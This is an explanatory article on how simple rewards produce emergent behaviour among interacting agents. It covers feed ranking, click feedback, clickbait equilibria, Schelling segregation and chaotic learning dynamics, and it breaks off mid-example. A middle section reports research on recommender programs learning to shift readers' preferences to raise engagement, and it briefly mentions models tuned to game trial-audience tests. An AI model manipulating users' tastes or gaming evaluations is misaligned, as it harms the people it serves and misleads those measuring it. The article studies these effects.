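# How simple reward objectives produce collective behaviour in multi-agent systems

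## Agents, rewards and collective behaviour

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that share an environment and affect one another's results. An agent is a program, robot or person that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, for example a pricing program at a petrol station, a driverless car or someone who posts on a social network. Each agent may pursue something simple, such as profit, survival or attention, and the group can still settle into a pattern that nobody specified and that is hard to predict by studying any one member. Social scientists have studied such patterns among people for decades. The patterns matter for artificial intelligence because, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues pointed out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon have to interact.

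A small experiment in the same work shows how much testing a model alone can miss. The researchers trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it. In 40 simulated scenes, the two models together failed to clear a path 31 times, while models without the extra training failed twice.

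### Rewards and policies

A reward is the number that training or payment pushes an agent to increase. A policy is the rule, often a neural network, that an agent uses to turn what it observes into an action. The program that orders a social media feed has both. It observes a reader's past behaviour and a pool of candidate posts, and it acts by ranking the posts. In the simplest case, its reward is the number of clicks. Companies usually also count likes, replies, reposts and viewing time as engagement. Engagement-based ranking orders the feed by the reactions that a model predicts for each post.

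X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its feed. According to the trade site PPC Land, the system estimates the probability that a given reader will like each candidate post, reply to it, click on it, linger on it, report it, mute its author or take other actions. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. The news site Social Media Today listed the weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, about 5 for a reply, about 20 for copying the link, −43 for tapping "not interested" and −234 for a report.

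Suppose a reader has a 10% chance of liking a holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. If a like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5, the photo scores 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.10. A provocative remark with a 2% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply scores 0.01 + 0.30 = 0.31, so it ranks above the photo. If there is also a 0.1% chance that the reader reports the remark, its score drops to 0.076, below the photo's. Small choices about weights determine which kind of post ranks higher, and X keeps adjusting them. In *X AI Algorithm Update* (December 2026), Mick, who reads each release of the code, put the weight of a like at 0.708 and that of "not interested" at −55.72.

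People who post are agents too, and they can learn what the ranking rewards. If a reply counts as much as ten likes, begging for replies is a sensible way to raise a post's ranking. X has responded by labelling such posts. According to X's own description, they get no points for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm that this rule was already in effect.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions followed by more reward become more frequent. A ranking program trained this way on clicks tries different orderings of posts and gradually favours those that people click on. It can do this without any information about why people click or which posts are good.

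Ranking posts by past clicks can start a self-reinforcing loop, in which an outcome makes more of the same outcome more likely. In a feed with two equally good posts, the top position might draw 10 clicks from every 100 readers and the second position 5. Whichever post gets the first click moves to the top, and after 1,000 readers it leads by roughly 100 clicks to 50, which looks very much like a difference in quality.

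The Gini coefficient measures the resulting inequality on a scale from 0 (all equal) to 1 (maximal inequality). It is the average absolute difference in holdings over all ordered pairs of agents, including each agent paired with itself, divided by twice the mean holding. If four writers get 25 clicks each, the coefficient is 0. A split of 70, 10, 10 and 10 gives 0.45. If one writer gets all 100 clicks, the coefficient is 0.75, and it approaches 1 as the number of writers with none grows.

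### Equilibrium and the social dilemma

An equilibrium is a state in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. It need not be a good state. If every writer on the feed uses lurid headlines, a writer who stops will lose clicks to the others. The lurid feed is therefore an equilibrium, even if the writers would do just as well, and their readers better, if all the writers switched to plain headlines. Learning agents don't always reach an equilibrium. Some cycle through the same behaviours or behave chaotically.

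The lurid feed is close to a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains from an action that leaves the group worse off when everyone takes it. Suppose ten agents share a fish pond. An agent that takes one extra unit of fish gains 3, but every agent, including the taker, loses 1 because the stock shrinks. The taker has a net gain of 2, while the group gains 3 and loses 10, for a net loss of 7.

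Every agent faces the same payoffs, so all ten take, and each ends up with 3 − 10 = −7. If one agent alone held back, it would give up the 3 and avoid a loss of only 1, leaving it at −9. Everyone taking is therefore an equilibrium, although all ten would be better off if nobody took anything.

Group size matters as much as the reward. Let *b* be the taker's gain and *c* the loss to each of *n* agents. Taking benefits the individual whenever *b* is greater than *c*, and harms the group whenever *b* is less than *n* × *c*. With two agents at the pond, the extra unit brings a gain of 3 and a total loss of 2, so the pair benefits. With three agents, the group breaks even. With four or more, there is a dilemma, though neither the reward nor the agent has changed, so a test with only one or two agents could miss it.

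Unlike agents in a single round, agents that meet repeatedly can respond to what others did before. Hammond and colleagues describe how one agent's over-use can lead the others to take more as well, which speeds up the collapse, but repeated dealings can also build trust. It is much harder to work out on paper which outcome a group of learning agents will reach.

### Emergent behaviour in the weak sense

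In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a definition of emergence for cases that are hard to work out on paper. A state of a whole system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the outside conditions and the rules that govern the system's parts, but only by simulation, which means applying the rules step by step to see what results. A stronger notion of emergence says the whole has causal powers that do not come from the activity of its parts. Bedau found that idea "uncomfortably like magic" and saw little use for it in science.

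Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. Its only rule is that a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, expands irregularly and throws off debris in all directions. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to run it. The pattern settles down after 1,103 steps, inside a region of 51 by 109 cells.

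Bedau denies that this is due to the observer's ignorance. An immensely fast calculator would reach step 1,103 sooner but would still have to go through the steps. Mathematics supports the general point, because one can build a universal computer inside the Game of Life, and so no procedure can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever stabilise.

Nobody has a proof of that kind for most groups of trained agents, so the working definition of emergent behaviour is looser. It is a group pattern that nobody told or directly rewarded any agent to produce, that arises from the agents' interaction, and that in practice people find only by running or simulating the system. Bedau allowed for looser versions like this, including cases where a shortcut exists but has far too many steps for any human to grasp. The fish pond does not meet the strict standard because one line of arithmetic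 is enough to predict the outcome, even though it was unwanted and unplanned.

Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, objects that needing simulation is not enough to make something emergent, because a shapeless scatter of cells may also need simulating and few people would call it a pattern. Berenstain therefore adds that the state of the whole must be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than a full list of the parts captures it. Other researchers go further and define emergence by the information that parts carry jointly. AI researchers also use "emergent" for new abilities of a single model as it grows, and for broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised set of examples). Neither is emergence in the sense used here.

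### Schelling's model

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the best-known social example by hand in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), using two kinds of counter on a board of 13 by 16 squares. He scattered 138 counters at random and left the other squares empty. A counter stays put if at least half of its neighbours in the eight surrounding squares are of its own kind. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition.

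At the start, the two kinds had on average 53% and 46% like neighbours, and 43 counters were due to move. Each move changes two neighbourhoods. The counter's old neighbours of the same kind lose a like neighbour, which may cause another of them to move, and its new neighbourhood becomes more attractive to its own kind and less attractive to the other. When the moves stopped in one run, five-sixths of neighbours were alike for one kind and four-fifths for the other. The number of counters with no unlike neighbours had risen from 13 to 54. The rule did not require this separation, since an alternating checkerboard would also have met it for every counter.

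Segregation rose sharply with the share of like neighbours that each counter required. When counters needed about a third of their neighbours to be alike, like neighbours outnumbered unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1. When they needed half, the ratio was more than 4 to 1, with most of the rise between about 35% and 50%. In another variant, counters needed only three of their own kind nearby, regardless of how many of the other kind were present, yet they became about as segregated. Schelling concluded that one usually cannot infer individual motives from the pattern of the group.

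Schelling was cautious about applying the model to American cities, the case that prompted the work. The model shows that mild preferences can produce sharp separation, but not that they did so in Chicago. It leaves out organised discrimination and differences in income, and Schelling was willing to rank individual choice third in importance behind them.

Mathematicians and economists have since proved some of what Schelling found by moving counters. *Schelling Segregation with Strategic Agents* (2018) lets agents choose their locations and proves that the version closest to Schelling's original always reaches an equilibrium. In *Tipping and Residential Segregation* (2011), Zhang showed in a related model that complete segregation prevails almost all of the time, even though every agent prefers a mixed neighbourhood, because a segregated layout is less likely to tip into a different one.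 The general tendency can therefore be established without simulation, but the layout of the clusters in a particular run still has to be simulated.

### From fixed rules to learned behaviour

Schelling wrote the policy his agents followed, which was to count their neighbours and then stay or move. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes only the reward, and the agents learn their own ways of collecting it. *Segregation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning and Agent Based Modeling* (Sert, Bar-Yam and Morales, 2019) applied this approach to Schelling's setting. Two kinds of agent lived on a 50 by 50 grid, and each agent saw only the 11 by 11 patch around it. Each kind had one neural network that estimated the total future reward of each possible move, and the agent took the move with the highest estimate. Rewards were discounted by a factor of 0.98 per step, so a reward fifty steps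 away was worth a little over a third of an immediate one.

An agent earned +1 for each agent of its own kind that came into view and −1 for each of the other kind. It earned 0.1 for every step it survived, and lost 1 each time it died, stood still or tried to enter an occupied square. To give the two kinds a reason to meet, the researchers then added a rule that when an agent ran into one of the other kind, one of them died and the winner got an extra step of life and a bonus, which they set at 0, 25, 50 or 75.

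Without the bonus, the two kinds separated into patches. They mixed as the bonus rose, which is not very surprising when a single win outweighs the penalty for two dozen neighbours of the other kind. Younger agents hunted while older ones stayed among their own kind, and the hunters formed larger packs as the bonus grew. No reward depended on age or on forming packs, although the standing +1 for company may explain some of the clustering.

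Sert and colleagues then looked for the age split in United States census data and found a correlation of 0.4 between a neighbourhood's segregation and the median age of its residents. This fits the simulation, but many other factors, such as house prices, could also explain it, and American neighbourhoods have no equivalent of the simulation's hunting.

A chronological feed differs from one that learns in the same way. When agents follow a fixed rule, researchers need to work out what happens when everyone follows it. If the agents learn from a reward instead, researchers must also work out what each agent will learn to do, which keeps changing because the other agents are learning at the same time.

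### Kinds of evidence

Researchers study these questions through proofs, simulations, controlled experiments and observation of systems already in use, such as the pricing algorithms German petrol stations adopted from 2017. These methods support different claims.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, such as Zhang's model | A pattern must follow, or nearly always follows, from stated assumptions | Real agents rarely meet the assumptions, and learning makes proofs hard |
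| Simulation, such as the work of Schelling and of Sert and colleagues | Certain rules or rewards can produce a pattern, and some settings strengthen or weaken it | The result may depend on details of an invented world |
| Experiment, such as the driving test by Hammond and colleagues | Changing one condition, with the rest held constant, changes the outcome | Groups are small, periods short and tasks artificial |
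| Field observation, such as the petrol-price research | The pattern occurs in a real system, at a size one can measure | Many things change at once, so the cause is hard to isolate |

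## Mathematical models of competition for engagement

The simplest mathematical model of a feed has two identical posts and no strategy. Each post starts with one click, and each new click goes to a post with probability equal to its share of the clicks so far. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, because it is equivalent to repeatedly drawing a ball at random from an urn and putting it back with another ball of the same colour.

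### Clicks that attract clicks

The first post gets the first click with probability 1/2. If it does, it has two of the three clicks, so it gets the next with probability 2/3, the one after that with probability 3/4, and so on. Its chance of getting the first ten clicks is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11, which cancels to 1/11.

Every other split is just as likely. Suppose the first post takes *k* of the ten clicks. Whatever order the clicks come in, their probabilities have denominators 2, 3, …, 11, and numerators 1 to *k* for the first post and 1 to 10 − *k* for the second. The probability of any particular order is therefore *k*! × (10 − *k*)! / 11!, where *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. There are 10! / (*k*! × (10 − *k*)!) such orders, and multiplying the two expressions gives 10!/11!, or 1/11. The probability that one post takes all ten clicks is 2/11, about 18%,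 compared with 0.2% if a fair coin toss had decided each click.

As two identical posts collect clicks, each click changes their shares of the total less than the one before, so the shares settle. Each post's share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1, so more clicks do not even out the split. In one run out of five, one of the posts ends up with more than 90% of the clicks.

A ranking formula may also give popular posts more than their proportional share of visibility. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) studies the case where a post with *x* clicks has visibility *x*^*p*. If *p* is below 1, identical posts end up with equal shares. If *p* is above 1, one post eventually gets every further click. If two posts start with one click each and *p* = 2, the post that gets the first new click has four times the other's visibility and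 an 80% chance of getting the second. The chance that one post gets all of the first ten new clicks is 60%, and the chance that it gets every new click forever is 54%.

The proof assigns each post a clock that rings at random times, and the post gains a click at each ring. While a post has *j* clicks, its average wait for the next ring is 1/*j*^*p*. If the waits follow an exponential distribution, the chance that a given clock rings first equals that post's share of visibility, so the order of the rings follows the same probabilities as the order of clicks in the feed. With *p* = 2, the average time a post needs to collect infinitely many clicks is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64. One post reaches infinitely many clicks first, and the other never gets more than the finite number it has by then. With *p* = 1, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so both posts keep collecting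 clicks.

The winner can take a long time to emerge. Oliveira proved that the probability that the losing post collects more than *n* clicks shrinks only in proportion to *n*^(1 − *p*). If *p* is 1.1, multiplying *n* by ten lowers that probability by only about a fifth, so a feed heading for a monopoly could look balanced for months.

Posts usually differ in quality. In *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023) multiply each item's visibility by a fixed attractiveness and work out the long-run result. The table applies their results to two posts that start with one click each.

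| Visibility grows with | Identical posts | One post twice as attractive |
|---|---|---|
| the square root of clicks | Equal shares | The better post gets 80% |
| clicks, in proportion | Random shares, fixed largely by the early clicks | The better post's share approaches 100% |
| the square of clicks | One post, chosen by chance, takes all later clicks | Either can win; the worse post has a 10% chance of taking every click from the start |

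Under proportional feedback, the better post thus wins eventually, however small its advantage, but the gap in clicks enormously exaggerates the difference in quality. When feedback is faster than proportional, a worse post can stay ahead permanently through luck. A post's share of clicks does not measure its quality in either case.

### Quality and clickbait

Nobody in the urn reacts to anything. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let the creators respond to the ranking. Each creator makes one item and chooses how much quality *q* and how many gaming tricks *g*, such as lurid headlines, to put into it. In their main example:

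- the reader's benefit is *q* − *g*/*t* + α
- the item's engagement is *q* + *g*
- the creator's cost is *q* + γ*g*

Here *t* is the reader's tolerance for tricks, α is the benefit of an item made with no effort, and γ is the cost of a unit of tricks, which is less than 1, the cost of a unit of quality. Readers skip any item that would give them a negative benefit. The platform shows the remaining item with the highest engagement. Its creator earns 1, and all creators incur their costs whether or not their item is shown.

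Clickbait raises engagement as much as quality does and is easier to produce, so a creator adds it until the reader is about to leave. Beyond that point, a creator who adds more clickbait must also raise quality to keep the reader. Higher-quality items on the platform therefore also have more clickbait.

No fixed choice can be an equilibrium, because a rival could choose a slightly higher *g* and win. Creators therefore randomise. Suppose there are two creators, and readers have *t* = 1 and α = 0. Readers stay only if *q* is at least *g*, so creators set *q* = *g*, which costs (1 + γ)*g*. If each creator picks *g* uniformly at random between 0 and 1/(1 + γ), the chance of winning with a given *g* is (1 + γ)*g*, which equals its cost. Every choice in the range has an expected profit of zero, and any higher *g* costs more than the prize, so neither creator can do better by changing.

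The reader sees the higher of the two draws, which on average is two-thirds of the maximum. Mean quality is therefore (2/3)/(1 + γ). It is 0.67 when tricks take no effort, 0.44 when γ is 0.5, and close to 0.33 when tricks take nearly as much effort as quality. Quality falls as tricks become harder because creators still need them to win, and the tricks use up more of the prize's value.

Immorlica and colleagues infer that publishing ranking formulas, as X does, may improve what people consume, since it makes gaming easier. Their own equations give some reason for caution. In the case above, the reader's net benefit is zero however much effort tricks take. If α is 1 instead of 0, raising γ from 0 to 0.9 cuts mean quality from 0.67 to about 0.005, but raises the reader's mean benefit from 0 to 0.27, because the items contain fewer tricks. Showing items at random would do better still, because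 creators would then put no effort into quality or tricks, and each reader would get the full baseline benefit of 1. With identical readers and a positive baseline, engagement-based ranking always leaves readers worse off than random choice. With varied readers, it can leave them better or worse off.

When readers vary in their tolerance for tricks, a platform can also lose engagement by optimising for it. Suppose again that there are two creators, that tricks take creators no effort, and that α is 1. Half the readers have almost no tolerance for tricks and the other half have *t* = 0.5. In equilibrium, each creator spends half the time making trick-free items for the intolerant readers, with engagement between 0 and 0.5. The rest of the time, the creator makes clickbait that intolerant readers skip, with engagement between 0.5 and 0.875.

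Average engagement is 0.61 among tolerant readers, who see clickbait whenever either creator has made some, and 0.21 among intolerant readers, who find nothing acceptable a quarter of the time. The overall average is 0.41. If the platform ranked by quality alone, creators would gain nothing from clickbait and both would compete for all readers. Average engagement would be 0.67, all of it from quality. Ranking by engagement splits the audience, which weakens competition. Each creator spends an average of 0.19 on quality instead of 0.5, and the difference becomes profit or lost opportunity.

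This result holds only if readers differ, because when they are all alike, ranking by engagement gets at least as much engagement as ranking by quality. A platform also can't observe quality directly, though it could ask some readers for ratings and use those.

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the link between quality and tricks in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who rated tweets from their own feeds. They measured quality by likes and tricks by the tweet author's apparent anger, and found weak correlations of 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are also a form of engagement, so the same correlation would appear if anger simply attracted likes.

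### Creators who specialise

Creators also choose their subjects. In *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024), each creator divides a fixed amount of content among several features, which are dimensions of taste that an algorithm extracts from people's ratings. The better an item matches a reader's tastes, the more likely the platform is to show it and the more the reader engages with it.

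Because the match counts twice, creators earn more by specialising than by mixing features, and in equilibrium each one concentrates on a single feature. Under the simplest display rule, an item with match *x* earns *x*²/(*x* + *S*) from a reader, where *S* is the total match of its rivals. If *S* is 1 and there are two readers with opposite tastes, a creator who serves one of them perfectly earns 1/2 from that reader and nothing from the other. A creator who serves both half as well earns 1/6 from each, or 1/3 in total.

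Different creators also choose different features, at least when the display rule follows readers' tastes closely. If 70 readers want only football, 30 want only cooking and there are ten creators, seven make football content and three make cooking content. This split is proportional to the audience, though nobody assigns the subjects. Each creator gets ten readers' worth of attention and would get less by switching. A football creator who switched to cooking would share 30 readers with three others and get 7.5, and a cooking creator who switched to football would share 70 readers with seven others and get 8.75.

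Acharya and colleagues then computed equilibria for 100 creators, with reader tastes taken from a set of film ratings. They varied how randomly the platform chose items. With a great deal of randomness, every creator made the same kind of content, aimed at the most popular feature. With little randomness, creators made more varied content, and both they and readers did better. Personalised ranking therefore increased variety, contrary to the common worry that it reduces it. This result depends on how creators are rewarded. Acharya and colleagues contrast it with an earlier model in which creators want only exposure and all end up making the same average content.

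*Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025) studies regularisation, which pulls the estimate of a reader's tastes towards a default to reduce random error. The best amount of regularisation was consistently smaller when creators competed than when the content was fixed, which supports the broader point that a platform should choose its settings with creators in mind.

### Changing what readers want

A ranking program might also increase engagement by changing its readers' preferences. The earliest source that *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites for this idea is Albanie and others (2017). The computer scientist Stuart Russell made it widely known in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that the way to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", and that people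 with extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

In this argument, a program's reward counts only engagement, not changes in readers' tastes. Some tastes produce more engagement than others, perhaps because more content suits them or because the people who hold them react more strongly. What people see can affect their tastes, so a program that plans ahead may give up some clicks now to move readers towards tastes that produce more engagement later.

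Suppose a reader with broad interests clicks on 30 of every 100 posts, while a reader devoted to a single topic clicks on 60. Suppose also that a program could turn the first reader into the second by showing ten posts that get only two clicks in total. The next 90 posts would then get 54 clicks, for a total of 56 from 100 posts instead of 30. A program that optimised only for the next click would never show those ten posts in order to change the reader's tastes, though it could still change them by accident.

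*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) defines tampering as learnable when influencing a reader's preferences would help the recommender program reach its goal. This incentive is necessary for tampering to occur but not sufficient, because training may never find the strategy.

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated readers. A program trained by reinforcement learning on long-run engagement made the readers' preferences converge on one point, and a short-sighted program did the same to a lesser degree. As a baseline, the researchers used how preferences would drift under random recommendations. On a score that penalised departures from such baselines, the long-run program did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which in turn did 40% worse than a program trained to avoid these shifts. The researchers took the simulation's rule for how tastes change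 from earlier theory, so the results show that the incentive can matter but not how much it matters to real people. According to the researchers, nobody had measured the size of that effect as of 2022.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* expresses doubt that recommender systems change what people want. Changing people is hard, and the resulting gain in engagement might be tiny compared with random noise and the easier gain from showing people what they already like. Introducing someone to a new channel also raises later clicks without changing what that person wants.

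Click records alone are unlikely to show why a recommender system's predictions have improved. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that the system could have learned about its users, the users could have changed on their own, or the system could have changed their behaviour. Experiments that assign people to different rankings can separate these explanations.

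### Rational creators, fixed readers and a single platform

The clickbait game makes the strong assumption that creators know how readers will respond and randomise in exactly the right proportions. It also has asymmetric equilibria. With three creators, for instance, one may make no effort while the other two compete.

The specialisation result relies on weaker assumptions about creators. In the simulations by Acharya and colleagues, creators took turns switching to whichever feature earned the highest reward at the time. On the film data, they settled into an equilibrium in all 360 runs at moderate and high levels of randomness, and in 342 at the lowest. When the platform always showed the best match, they settled in only 269. Creators are therefore most likely to keep switching under the rankings that serve readers best, and an equilibrium is then a poor guide to what readers will see.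 Real creators also don't know exactly how changing their content will affect its ranking.

The assumption that readers don't change is stronger, since people who keep seeing bad content may become choosier. *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) lets both creators and readers adapt. In one of its three regimes, a fall in quality makes the audience more selective, which restores the incentive to make good content, so quality oscillates instead of collapsing. This recovery depends on how much effort it takes to tell good content from bad. Generative AI may increase that effort, and in the model, it is better to help people tell the difference before quality has fallen.

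Both the clickbait game and the specialisation model have only one platform. The clickbait equations can represent a rival as an increase in the benefit that readers could get elsewhere. If readers are identical, *t* = 1, α = 1 and tricks take no effort, the average item shown has quality 0.67 and 1.67 units of tricks, and readers gain nothing. If a rival platform offers them a benefit of 1, tricks fall to 0.67, quality stays the same and readers gain 1. Competition between platforms could therefore remove much of the harm, provided readers can switch easily and judge an item before consuming it.

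### Creators with generative AI

Generative AI changes the costs in these models. In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, Chaimanowong (2026) assumes that creators can either make an item to their own taste at a cost or take a free one from an AI system, whose output has its own mix of topics. In the model, readers cannot tell AI-made items from creator-made ones, and an item earns less as more items cover its topic.

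Suppose readers divide equally between two topics, but the AI system produces 80% of its items on one of them. In one version of the model, the likes on each topic equal the square root of the product of its share of readers and its share of items. If everyone uses AI, total likes are √(0.5 × 0.8) + √(0.5 × 0.2) = 0.95, compared with 1 when content matches demand. An item on the neglected topic earns 1.58, while a random AI item earns 0.95 on average. Before the platform takes its cut, making an item on the neglected topic by hand is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than the difference, 0.63. At higher costs, every creator uses AI and the gap between content and demand remains, although readers and the platform would both be better off without that gap.

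Chaimanowong shows that the platform can raise its own profit by returning some revenue to certain creators, without having to detect AI use. The model leaves out differences in quality and assumes people who use AI make no effort to adapt its output.

AI can also affect creators by summarising their work for readers. In *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026), the effect depends on how reliable the summaries are. If no reader chooses the summaries, creators behave as they would without AI.

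Mass production creates a further problem when a platform tests new videos on a small trial audience. A creator can tailor the cover and the first three seconds to that test without improving the rest, and a language model trained to win an audience could learn to do the same with a headline. *After One-Click Video* (2026) presents a toy model of a platform with a fixed budget of trial views. If the number of new videos triples and, pessimistically, all the additions are tuned only to pass the test, good videos make up only about 7% of the model's top recommendation pool. More trial views alone would not solve the problem, because the test measures the part of the video that creators have learned to optimise.

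## Mathematical models of many agents learning at once

Unlike the creators in the clickbait game, real creators and programs trained by reinforcement learning have to find a good strategy by trial and error while their rivals do the same. When an agent learns alone, the best strategy stays the same. If a program is choosing between two slot machines, for example, the better machine stays better, so practice improves the program's estimate of which one that is. When several agents learn together, each agent's best strategy changes as the others adapt. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected reward can change even if its own policy and the environment stay the same. Proofs that a single learner will settle on a good policy therefore no longer apply.

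### The replicator equation

The usual starting point is the replicator equation, which biologists use to model evolution. An action's share grows in proportion to its payoff above the average:

change in *x* per unit of time = *x* × (payoff of the action − average payoff)

Here *x* can be the share of a population that uses the action or the probability that a single learner chooses it.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Row wins 1 from Column if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time. Suppose Row starts at 50% heads and Column at 80%. Heads then earns Row 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, tails earns −0.6, and Row's overall average is 0. With a step of half a time unit, Row's share of heads rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15, to 65%. Column doesn't change yet, because its two actions earn the same on average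 when Row plays heads half the time.

| Step | Row plays heads | Column plays heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 65% | 80% |
| 2 | 79% | 75% |
| 4 | 90% | 48% |
| 7 | 76% | 4% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% |

Row moves towards heads to match Column, Column moves to tails to avoid a match, and Row follows. By step 10 Row plays mostly tails, so Column has a reason to go back to heads, and the cycle repeats.

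Smaller steps don't make the players settle. If *x* and *y* are their probabilities of playing heads, the product *x*(1 − *x*)*y*(1 − *y*) stays constant when the steps are infinitely small. It starts at 0.04 in this example but is 0.0625 at the equilibrium, so the players circle the equilibrium for ever without reaching it. With the larger steps in the table, the product falls to 0.0025 as the players drift further from the equilibrium.

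### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

With three actions, the path can be chaotic. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, applied the replicator equation to two players of a modified rock-paper-scissors in which one player wins a small amount from the other when they tie. They compared this to two broadcasters competing for a time slot, one of which makes slightly better programmes of every type.

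When the reward for a tie was zero, play followed regular loops. When it was 0.25, the path depended on the players' starting mix of moves. One player always started with 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. The other started with 50% rock, a small share of paper and the rest scissors. The path was chaotic when that share was 1%, 2% or 3%, and regular when it was 4% or 5%. Chaotic and regular paths are so finely interwoven that one generally cannot predict which kind a given start will produce.

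The learning rule behind this result is idealised. Players adjust in infinitely small steps, know how each move would do on average against the opponent's current mix of moves, and never forget. Sato and colleagues argue that cleverer players would still not settle into regular loops, because a player who noticed a loop in an opponent's learning could exploit it. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners either reach the equilibrium or behave chaotically.

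In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) observed persistent cycles among people playing in a laboratory, where equilibrium theory predicts pure randomness. *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026) suggests that players responding to each other's biases could make their moves look more random. If one player favours rock, others respond with paper, which in turn encourages scissors. If the biases circulate without falling into a simple cycle, the three moves may become more equally frequent.

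### Large random games

Rock-paper-scissors might be a special case, so Galla and Farmer (2011) looked for typical behaviour in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* by generating two-player games with random payoffs, in which each player had 50 possible moves. Each player keeps a score for every move. In each round, the player reduces the old score by a fraction α, the rate of forgetting, and adds what the move would have earned on average against the opponent's current mix of moves. The probability of a move is proportional to *e* raised to β times its score, so a high β turns a small lead in score into a strong preference. With no forgetting, this learning rule becomes the replicator equation.

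Learning tended to settle when memories were short and one player's gain was close to the other's loss, and tended not to when memories were long and the two players' payoffs were unrelated. In the second case, some games produced repeating cycles and others produced chaos with so many dimensions that it was effectively random. A move could be very likely for a while and later have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². Payoffs alternated between quiet periods and bursts of large swings, much as prices do in financial markets.

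In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) measured how common the conditions for such behaviour are. They looked for cycles of best replies, in which each player's best answer to the other's last move leads the pair back to where they began, as in matching pennies. Among games with 30 possible moves and unrelated payoffs, 84% had at least one such cycle. Among games with ten moves and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, 97.3% did. They also ran six learning rules, including reinforcement learning and one that anticipates the opponent's next move, on 1,000 random games with 20 moves. The relative size of the cycles accounted for more than three-quarters of the variation in how often each rule failed to settle.

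These percentages describe random games, not markets or social networks. Pangallo and colleagues compare these games to the ecologist Robert May's random food webs, which were unstable when large, even though many real ecosystems persist. Games whose rules people design, such as markets, may have fewer cycles, but that would need evidence.

The more players a game has, the harder it is for their learning to settle. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) used the same learning rule and calculated how much players must forget for all of them to reach a single resting point. When players' payoffs are unrelated and each player has very many moves, the ratio α/β, with β suitably rescaled, must exceed √(*e*(*p* − 1)), where *p* is the number of players. This threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16 for a hundred. The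 researchers could check the theory by simulation only up to five players with four moves each, where the match was rough. The model also assigns a separate random payoff to each combination of moves, whereas drivers, for example, mostly care how many others are on the road.

### Three sources of unpredictability

Chaos makes a group hard to predict because small errors in measuring its starting point grow. On the most chaotic path that Sato and colleagues measured with ties worth 0.25, a small gap between two runs doubles about every 14 units of time. At that rate, an error of 0.001 grows to 0.1 after 94 units. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only 141 units.

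When a game has several equilibria, the outcome can be uncertain without chaos. Drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and the payoffs don't determine which. But someone who knows that most drivers started on the left can easily predict the outcome, and a small miscount rarely changes the prediction. Sanders and colleagues found many stable equilibria when players had long memories and partly shared interests, and the starting point determined which one the players reached.

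Simulation may also be the only way to find out what a group will do, as with the R pentomino in the Game of Life. Some of the runs by Sanders and colleagues looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly came to rest. They ran each game for up to 500,000 steps and classed it as chaotic if it had neither settled nor begun to repeat, so a longer run could have changed the label. Some questions can be answered without simulation. The constant product in matching pennies gives the players' entire loop, and the formula for forgetting predicts whether a typical large game will settle, though not which moves the players will end up choosing.

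### Predictable averages and damped cycles

In the zero-sum games that Sato and colleagues studied, each player's long-run average payoff equals the equilibrium payoff even when learning is chaotic, although payoffs in single rounds vary more.

In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for a large population whose members all want to avoid congestion. Suppose drivers choose daily between two roads. The delay on road A is 0.7 times the share of drivers who take it, and the delay on road B is 0.3 times its share. At equilibrium, 30% of drivers take road A, and the delay on each road is 0.21.

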